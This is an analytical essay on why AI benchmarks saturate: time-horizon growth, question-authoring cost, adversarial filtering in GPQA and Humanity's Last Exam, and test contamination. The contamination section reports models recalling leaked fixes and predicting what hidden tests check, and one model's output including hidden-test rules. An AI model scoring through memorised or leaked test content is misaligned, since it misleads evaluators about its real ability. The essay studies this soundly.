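Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. An eight-hour question is three doublings away, so models have even odds of solving it after 12 months. A 64-hour question is six doublings away, so that takes 24 months. If authoring time rises in proportion to solving time, spending eight times as long writing a question delays this point by one year.

The next table repeats the calculation for three doubling times, always starting from a horizon of one hour.

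| Solving time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 21 months | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 64 hours | 42 months | 24 months | 21.6 months |
| 512 hours | 63 months | 36 months | 32.4 months |

The first and last columns use measured rates. METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its original set of tasks. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, eight times the work delays saturation by a little under 11 months.

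The starting point has changed even more than the rate. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, models would have reached even odds of finishing eight-hour tasks more than eight months ago and would reach them on 64-hour tasks in two and a half months. To stay below even odds for another year, a task would have to take a person about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. To last two years, it would have to take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

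Making questions longer also reduces how many can be written. Suppose authors have 1,000 hours in total and each question takes as long to write as to solve. They can write 125 eight-hour questions or about 16 64-hour questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is about 4.5 percentage points with 125 questions and 12.5 points with 16. The harder benchmark would take longer to saturate, but it would distinguish similar models much less reliably.

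Authors can't avoid the extra work by joining short questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task in METR's sense is a single piece of work that people can't simply divide up, such as debugging a complex system where every repair reveals new faults.

Models also need time to go from even odds to near-perfect scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version of METR's method in which a model's log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, whenever the solving time doubles. Going from 50% to 90% then takes ln(9) / β doublings of the horizon. With an illustrative β of 0.6, that is about 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the current rate. This delay is the same for eight-hour and 64-hour questions, so it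 doesn't change how much later models solve the longer ones.

### How far to trust the time horizon

The calculation assumes that the time people take to solve a task predicts how hard it is for a model. This is true on average, but individual tasks vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. A benchmark of eight-hour questions would therefore contain some that models solve long before the predicted date and others that they solve long after.

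Nguyen and Fithian tested how solving time relates to difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that, between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for models. Outside that range, the curve was close to the straight line that METR assumes. An author who turns a five-minute question into a 25-minute one may therefore gain very little, but going from one hour to eight should still help.

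Measurements of long tasks are less certain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them remains expensive because each attempt takes weeks.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people. At the current rate, that would shift every predicted date by a little over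 four months but leave the gaps between them unchanged. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

These results mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different time horizons, so the 40-hour starting point doesn't directly apply to a chemistry or history benchmark. The benefit of eight times the work depends only on the doubling time, so that estimate carries over better.

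### The rising cost of useful questions

Esposito and Zhang describe the same problem in terms of cost. A question separates the best systems well only when its difficulty is close to their ability, c. If C(θ) is the lowest cost of producing a question of difficulty θ, then a useful question costs about C(c), and this cost rises as the systems improve.

Esposito and Zhang also assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the one before (the first and second derivatives of C are both positive). Their reason is that very few people can write questions at the limit of what the best systems can do. This assumption is plausible, but it is not a finding.

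If each unit of difficulty doubles the solving time, and authoring cost is proportional to solving time, then the cost is C(θ) = C(0) × 2^θ, so it rises exponentially with difficulty. With an AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the cost of a useful question grows about tenfold each year. A question that takes eight hours at $100 an hour costs $800. An equally useful one would cost about $8,100 a year later and about $81,000 the year after that.

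However, the shape of the cost curve depends on how one measures difficulty. If a unit of difficulty were an extra hour of solving time, the same costs would lie on a straight line. Someone planning a benchmark learns more from how much the cost grows each year than from the curvature.

Esposito and Zhang use data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that sells expert work, to support the claim that such expertise is scarce. The company benefits if customers believe that expert judgement is rare and valuable. The data are also a poor test of the assumption about cost, because pay can show that an hour of highly skilled work is expensive, but not how many more hours a harder question takes.

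Their model can also explain why organisers buy so few hours. A good benchmark helps many people who don't pay for it, including customers, regulators and rival developers. If the producer captures only a fraction of the total benefit, it will stop investing earlier than would be best for everyone. For example, suppose the benefit of one more unit of investment is 100 / I, where I is the amount already invested, and its cost is I. The best level for society is 10 units, where the two are equal. A producer that captures a quarter of the benefit gains only 25 / I from one more unit, so it stops at 5.

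People may keep making hard benchmarks even as costs rise. Adamczewski argues that the benefits may grow too, because knowing what AI systems can do becomes more important as they become more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one that still worked would be extremely valuable.

AI can also help authors, although the gain may not last long. Adamczewski's best guess is that it doubles the speed of his own development work. If authors could write questions twice as fast, they could make each one twice as long for the same money. By the formula above, that would keep a benchmark unsolved for one more doubling time, or 3.6 months. To keep up, authors would have to double their speed again every 3.6 months.

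### Questions that draw on years of study

The weakest step in the argument is inferring solving time from authoring time. A chemist may need only an hour to write a question that would take most people months to answer, because the chemist has studied the subject for ten years. Such a question seems to contain more than an hour of work.

Part of this objection disappears if the solver has the same training. The people who attempt METR's tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR doesn't count those years in the solving time. Likewise, a chemistry question should be timed on chemists. For GPQA, experts tried questions from one another's fields, and Burnham notes that this showed how hard the chemistry questions were for physicists. Language models have trained on large amounts of text in both subjects, so a question that a physicist can't answer may still be routine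 for a model.

The harder case is a question that relies on knowledge only the author has. Another expert may need up to the total time the author spent on the earlier private work behind the answer and on working out the answer while writing the question. Suppose a mathematician spends 300 hours proving an unpublished result and then three hours writing a question about it. A colleague might need 303 hours to solve it, about a hundred times the authoring time.

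Publishing a result can remove most of that difficulty for a model. If the paper was in the model's training data and the model can recall the result, only the last three hours of work make the question harder, not the 300 before them. The length of the author's study therefore matters less than whether its results are available to read. Much of what an expert learns in ten years comes from textbooks and papers, and developers train models on the same kind of text.

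An expert with an unpublished result could still write a very hard question in an afternoon, so authoring time is not a strict limit. But each expert has only a few such results, and most researchers would rather publish them. For 303 hours of work, a $500 prize comes to $1.65 an hour, and even the $5,000 prize comes to $16.50. Reviewers would also have trouble recognising the question's value, because they could check the author's written proof in a few hours without learning how long it would take someone else to find it.

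Some questions are hard for reasons unrelated to the author's knowledge. For example, anyone with a computer can instantly multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which may take far longer to find.

A long authoring time doesn't guarantee a hard question. An author can spend a week looking for an idea, checking the wording and testing the grading program, and still produce a question that a colleague solves in 20 minutes.

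## Why do questions chosen to be hard not stay hard?

Authors who lack the resources to write long questions can write many short ones and keep the hardest. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues did this for GPQA by favouring science questions that specialists could answer and other scientists could not. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that chosen AI models get wrong.

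Both methods find questions that are hard for a particular group of people or models. Newer models may have knowledge or skills that the group lacked, in which case the questions are no longer hard for them.

### Questions that outsiders can't answer

Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University (NYU), released GPQA in November 2023. They hired 61 contractors who had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, and paid them about $95 an hour on average. Each question has four answer options and went through the same steps:

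1. A specialist wrote the question and explained the answer.
2. A second specialist in the field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer revised it.
3. A third specialist tried the revised question.
4. Three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web but not use AI models, and they spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

GPQA's question writers earned bonuses when other specialists got a question right and when outsiders got it wrong, so they had an incentive to write questions that separated the two groups. The specialists scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives these figures for the 198-question Diamond subset, but a post by the GPQA team on NYU's website gives 65% as the specialists' score on the complete set.

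Random guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%.

This gap shows that the questions need specialised knowledge, but they may not need long reasoning. A chemist who knows how a certain class of molecules reacts may need only two more steps to reach the answer.

Language models have trained on text from all these fields. Suppose a test has equal numbers of biology, physics and chemistry questions, and every specialist scores 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two. A single specialist would score 44% on the whole test. A model that knew each field as well as its specialists, and reasoned no better than they do, would score 65%. It could score higher by combining what different specialists know, since the GPQA paper notes that even experts in the same narrow field can know different things.

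However, wide knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 had already trained on a vast range of text when GPQA came out, yet the best score on Diamond was only 38.8%. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recalls "a big spike around o1", a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Many of the questions probably needed an obscure fact and then several careful steps, and models eventually became good at both. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3% on Diamond in Artificial Analysis' tests.

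### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

HLE's organisers tested candidate questions on models first and showed them to expert reviewers afterwards. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the procedure:

1. A contributor entered a question, its answer and an explanation of the solution.
2. The submission site put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, the site also tried o1-mini and o1-preview.
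3. A question with a written answer passed only if every model failed. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, because it might have guessed.
4. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions that passed and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and the organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes.
5. The organisers and a group of trusted reviewers chose the final questions.

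According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that AI models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took 2,500 public questions and a private set. About one attempt in 28 became a public question, although contributors could try several versions of the same idea.

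The organisers later looked for questions that models answered correctly with web search but not without it. They checked each one by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI, which ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool.

Phan and colleagues knew that a question could fool a model without testing advanced knowledge, and they relied on reviewers to catch such questions. But the reviewers' instructions were mixed. One rule allowed questions below graduate level if the models had failed them, and another allowed difficult trivia. In the second round, reviewers were to give a low score to easy questions that models got wrong, and to questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program.

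One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Someone who has studied the anatomy can answer at once, but without that knowledge even a good reasoner can only guess. The question is very hard for most people and for the models of 2024, yet a model needs only one fact to answer it.

### One mathematician's attempts

In a blog post in early 2025, Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, described writing questions for HLE. When he took part, the site first tried each question on three basic models and, if they all failed, on two more advanced ones. Ardito decided to write only questions whose answer was a single whole number.

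Ardito began with group theory at the level of a good undergraduate, and the models solved everything. He then went through his master's notes. The basic models failed most of the hard questions he wrote, but o1 solved them on its first try. He estimated that a successful master's graduate could do them in a few hours at most.

Ardito finally got some questions through when he turned to modular representation theory, the subject of his doctorate, and asked for calculations based on fairly obscure theorems. The models still solved many of the questions he wrote. He stresses that this material wasn't necessarily harder. He considers some topics from his master's course definitely harder than the characters of finite groups, a central tool in his specialty, but many more people study those topics.

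Galois theory, which studies the symmetries among the solutions of an equation, also surprised Ardito. He expected it to trouble the models because the answers can be large numbers and similar questions can have very different answers, but none of his questions on it passed the screening. He attributes this to the models' training data, which contains plenty of Galois theory and very little about his own specialty.

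The benchmark included two of his questions. He had noticed that models sometimes reached the right number through invalid reasoning, so he tried to write questions where the natural guess would be wrong. This worked only once, and produced one of the two questions.

Ardito's account covers one person working in one subject, and he kept no record of the questions that failed the filter. Still, it shows how such a filter can steer an author. He tried topic after topic until the models failed, and they failed where little had been written rather than where the mathematics was deepest. A question like that stays hard only until a model learns the specialty, which a developer can achieve by training it on more text, without improving its reasoning.

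### Questions that survive by luck

A filter also keeps some questions that the models could have answered. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a question on one try and fail it on the next.

Suppose five models each have a 50% chance of solving any of 1,000 questions, and every attempt is independent. The chance that all five fail a given question is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so if we keep only the questions that all five fail, about 31 remain. Every model scored 0% on those 31 the first time. If the same models try them again, each will solve about half, even though none of them has improved.

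The next table repeats this for questions of different difficulty, starting with 1,000 of each.

| Chance that a model solves the question | Questions left after five failures | Questions each model solves on a second try |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 590 | 59 |
| 30% | 168 | 50 |
| 50% | 31 | 16 |

If an organiser began with all 4,000 questions, about 1,790 would survive the filtering. On a second try, each model would solve about 125 of those, or 7%, compared with 22.5% of the original 4,000. Filtering therefore makes the collection harder, but the models' initial score of zero is partly due to chance.

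Question writers can increase the role of luck by trying several variants of a question. If someone writes ten variants that each model solves half the time, the chance of finding at least one that all five models get wrong is 1 − (31/32)^10, or 27%. HLE's guidelines encouraged some retrying. When a model gave the right answer for the wrong reasons, contributors could change details such as the number of answer options until it failed.

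Real models train on much of the same text and often fail for the same reason, so their results are not independent. If the five models in the example always succeeded or failed together, 500 of the 1,000 questions would remain, and on a second try the models would again solve half of those.

Models still give inconsistent answers, even to simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and related prompts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something.

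The same effect appears when questions are chosen using people's answers. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that at most one of the three outsiders got right. If every outsider had a 34% chance of getting each question right, this rule alone would lower their score on the remaining questions to about 20%. Their actual score on Diamond was 22%, so the wrong options need not have been unusually tempting for the outsiders to do worse than random guessing.

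### How much of HLE's low start was luck?

When Phan and colleagues tested the finished benchmark, the models used to filter the questions got some answers right. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses. They deliberately kept those questions, and warned that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

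These scores limit how much luck could have been involved. If o1 got all its correct answers on questions that it solves half the time, such questions make up 16% of the benchmark. If it solves them only 10% of the time, they make up 80%. Questions that o1 solves 10% of the time would be truly hard for it, but a somewhat better model could solve many of them.

The filter seems to have picked out questions that expose models' fixed weaknesses, as well as questions they missed by bad luck. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored well below that, probably because the filter favoured questions whose wrong options attracted GPT-4o and similar models. The organisers also ran GPT-4o on a setting that removes most of the randomness, so it would tend to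 repeat its mistakes. A new model without the same weaknesses could gain a few points just by guessing.

Models that took no part in the filter provide a better test. If the low scores were mostly bad luck, those models should have done much better than the ones in the filter. They did not, so HLE was hard for the models of that time. xAI's Grok 2 scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 7.8%. Ardito found DeepSeek-R1's score reassuring because the model didn't exist when he was writing his questions.

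It was already less hard for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025, within days of the benchmark. With its reasoning effort set to high, it scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The breakdown by subject suggests why:

| Subject (text-only questions) | o1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 8.1% | 10.0% |
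| Chemistry | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Humanities | 8.8% | 5.2% |

The filter included o1 but not o3-mini, which would put o1 at a disadvantage in every subject. Yet o3-mini was far ahead only in mathematics and physics, where reasoning helps most, and it did worse in the humanities. The mathematics questions had passed the same filter as the humanities questions, but a model with better reasoning could solve them sooner. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so the gain there raised the total score considerably.

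### Earlier filtered datasets

Filtered questions had become easy for AI long before HLE. In 2018 Rowan Zellers and colleagues built SWAG, a test in which a system reads a short description of a scene and picks the most plausible ending. They generated many wrong endings by computer and kept the ones that simple models couldn't tell from the real ending. The best model scored below 60% at release, while people scored 88%. About two months later, Google's new model BERT scored 86%.

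Zellers and colleagues responded in 2019 with HellaSwag, which used BERT itself as the filter. BERT scored 47% and people scored almost 96%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95%. The better filter had delayed saturation by several years, but people still found the questions easy, and later models learned to answer them too.

*Adversarial NLI*, by Yixin Nie and colleagues (2020), shows more directly how a problem's difficulty depends on the model used to filter it. They asked people to write short reasoning problems that fooled a model, in three rounds. The first round was aimed at BERT and the other two at versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa. They then trained RoBERTa on problems from all three rounds and tested it on new ones. It scored about 74% on problems from the BERT round, but only 49% and 44% on those from the two RoBERTa rounds.

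A filter therefore measures how hard a question is for the models used in it. HLE improved on these datasets by also asking for expert knowledge, which makes its questions hard for most people too. But it still used 2024 models to decide which expert questions to keep.

### HLE scores since its release

The next table shows models' HLE scores without outside tools. The organisers measured the scores for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 come from their developers, as listed by the website There's An AI For That. Artificial Analysis measured the score for Claude Fable 5.

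| Model | Released | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 55.5% |

Models score higher when they can search the web or run programs. AI Stats, another site that lists scores, reports 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, almost eight points more than in the table. The site's highest score is 64.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The organisers had removed questions whose answers were easy to find online in 2025, but newer models can search more thoroughly, and they can run programs to do long calculations.

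By late 2026, HLE was losing its place as a standard test even though no model had come close to a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among "legacy" evaluations, along with GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question subset split evenly between knowledge and reasoning, in its main index of model ability.

Still, HLE lasted longer than some people involved had expected. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and Ardito was willing to bet that the benchmark wouldn't last past Christmas. The highest 2025 score listed by There's An AI For That is 44.4%, which xAI reported for Grok 4 Heavy in July.

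### What a filtered benchmark can still measure

Filtering may distort the starting score without invalidating later comparisons. The organisers measured the launch scores on new attempts after filtering, so those scores already include most of the gain that comes from trying again. Luck on another attempt therefore can't explain the rise from 8.0% to 55.5%, which is almost 1,200 more correct answers on 2,500 questions.

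The filter also gives no later model an advantage over another, because none of them was used in it. In the organisers' tests, GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. Comparing a model used in the filter with one that wasn't is less fair, especially when both scores are close to zero.

A low starting score also has practical value. Without filtering, a collection of expert questions would have included many that o1 could already solve, as Ardito's master's-level questions show. Those questions would have cost money to review and added little information about better models. In the example with 4,000 questions, filtering removed more than half of them and kept every question that the models had no chance of solving.

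But a low starting score is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero. Under the lifetime formula given earlier, how long scores take to rise from 10% to 90% depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A filter narrows that range, because it removes easy questions but can't add harder ones than people wrote. HLE's wide range of subjects may therefore have slowed the rise more than its filter did.

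GPQA supports the same conclusion. Guessing alone scores 25% on it, yet Burnham considers it to have been useful for about two years, until the winter of 2025. He contrasts it with supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks that o1 saturated as soon as it came out. He credits the effort that went into GPQA, with several experts checking each question and trying questions from other fields. This checking probably helped by removing bad questions as well as easy ones, so how long GPQA lasted isn't clear evidence that questions stay hard when experts do better on them than outsiders.

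HLE scores may also have risen because the organisers published all 2,500 questions with their answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists newer models separately because their developers could have seen the questions.

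## How much of a rising score comes from leaked questions?

Humanity's Last Exam publishes its questions, as most benchmarks do. Developers gather training text from the web, so a model may have been trained on a question and its answer before it is tested. This contamination can be fairly easy to show, because some models reproduce test questions when prompted, but it is much harder to work out how many points a model gained from it.

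### How questions leak

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by which precautions fail to stop them. Questions and answers can reach a model by several routes:

- Copies. The training data contain the question and its answer word for word. The model can then recall the answer, which raises its score on that question even if it has learned nothing else.
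- Paraphrases and discussions. Someone rewords the question, translates it or explains the solution on a forum. Filters that look for matching text miss this material, and the model may learn the method along with the answer. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions lifted a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.
- Sources. The author based the question on a paper, a medical case report or a bug fix that was already public. Keeping the question secret doesn't help, because the model may know the source. The score then partly measures memory, which is a problem only if the test is meant to measure something else.
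- Look-ups. A model with access to the web or to old project files finds the answer during the test. This can raise its score even on a benchmark that came out after its training ended, and the gain depends on what the evaluator lets the model reach.

### How many points a leak is worth

Let p be the share of questions that a model can answer unaided, f the share that leaked, and r the chance that it recalls a leaked answer it would otherwise have missed. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, the expected score is

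score = p + f × r × (1 − p)

Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked. A model can solve 60% of the leaked questions and 60% of the rest unaided, and it recalls the answers to 90% of the leaked questions it can't solve. It gets 420 of the 700 unleaked questions right. Of the 300 leaked ones, it can solve 180 and recalls the answers to 108 of the other 120. Its total score is 708, or about 71%.

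The leak covers 30% of the test but adds only 11 points, because the model could already answer most of the leaked questions. The same leak would add about 26 points for a model that could answer 5% of the questions without it, and about 3 points for a model that could answer 90%. Leaks can therefore distort scores most when a benchmark is new and hard.

A leak that reaches every model also makes them harder to tell apart. With the leak above, a model with a true ability of 80% would score 85.4%, so its lead over the 60% model would shrink from 20 points to 14.6. If the leak reaches only one model, it can change the ranking. For example, the 60% model would beat an uncontaminated model with a true ability of 70%.

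The formula also shows how large a leak would be needed to explain an entire rise in scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 55.5%. If ability had not improved at all, the newest model would have to recall the answers to 52% of the questions it couldn't solve. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, it would have to recall 74%. Leaks that large do occur, so we can't rule out this explanation from the arithmetic alone.

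### OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent evidence is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a model has to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers had published the fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub before the benchmark existed.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. One task involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

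OpenAI then set up an automated search for contamination:

1. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID and description, the real fix and the tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. It could change the instructions and the question, and could even write the opening words of the other model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. GPT-5 used the results to adjust its approach.
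4. When the judge found strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Staff then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of the description, which said that the software shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It reproduced the fix with the right file and function. The hint gave away much of this, but GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the real fix and not in the hint.
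- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task ID and a short account of the change. It named the file and function, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed and the programmer's comment above them. Those lines had been part of the public program, so it could have learned them without ever seeing the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. This is the strongest example, because the prompt contained nothing about the bug.

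The study proves that models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, or its score on the rest. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not use that memory in a normal test, and it might solve the task without it.

The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so even if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they would add only 6.2 points to its score. Leaks may also have helped with other tasks. These results don't establish OpenAI's conclusion that score gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark", though it may be true.

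OpenAI also probed SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete fix.

### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

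Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in one case copied a typo. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

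| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But this method exaggerates the effect of the leaks it detects, because it assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those questions unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, which is obviously not its real programming ability. If ERNIE could have solved 70% of the leaked questions, the leak would have raised its average score by about 5 points, not 16.6. On the other hand, the method misses any leak that a model uses without reciting it.

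The same study found signs of contamination in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which models complete by typing computer commands, its output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, and the model could have produced some of the rules without having seen the tests. For example, its output for a task about writing four-part choral music listed the range of each voice, which is standard textbook material.

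### New versions of old tests

A more direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K by writing GSM1k, a set of new problems similar in style and difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower for some model families and almost the same for others. Leaks and other forms of overfitting to GSM8K therefore explained only a small part of the high scores at the time.

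Recent coding results show larger drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions in which other researchers had changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. However, the changes may have made the tasks harder. Separating that effect from the effect of leaked questions would also require testing a model that had never seen the originals.

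Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can miss most of a leak's effect. Opoku and Banahene showed this by contaminating four small models on purpose. They chose 200 GSM8K questions and gave the models extra training that included 100 of them. Relative to the other 100, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked questions and by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. An auditor who compared the original and reworded questions would have seen a gap of only 6 points.

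By this estimate, the comparison misses about 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. One of the models scored slightly higher on the reworded questions, so the comparison would have shown no sign that it had seen leaked questions.

The reworded questions kept the same numbers and answers, so a model could still give a memorized answer. GSM1k avoids this problem because its questions are new. But a higher score on GSM8K than on GSM1k could come from either leaked questions or heavy practice on similar ones.

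### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training text. Li and Flanigan (2024), cited in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), found that models did better on datasets released before their cutoff than on later ones.

A drop after the cutoff may just mean that the later questions are harder. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps to check this. Suppose an older model's training data end between a winter set of questions and a spring set, while a newer model's data cover both. The older model falls from 70% on the winter questions to 55% on the spring ones, and the newer model falls from 75% to 69%. The newer model's drop suggests that the spring questions are about 6 points harder. The other 9 points or so of the older model's drop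 may be due to its having seen the winter questions.

A score that stays steady across a model's training cutoff is also poor evidence that the model is uncontaminated. *Test of Time* (2025) examined questions that a language model had generated from scientific papers. Scores did not fall after the cutoff, even though the researchers could show that the papers had contaminated the model. How scores changed at the cutoff depended heavily on how the questions were written, even when they came from the same material.

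### Planting test questions on purpose

The most reliable way to measure the effect is to train models on data with and without the test questions. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models. Some questions appeared many times and others not at all. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest and largest models, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

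| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Four copies of each question gave the larger model an extra 15.5 points. But many modern models train on at least ten times as much text per parameter as these models did, and the gain disappeared when models trained on enough new text. Bordt and colleagues also added four copies of each question partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but after 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

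The timing of a leak matters. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues found that models did not retain test questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and retained the most when the questions appeared in the last quarter.

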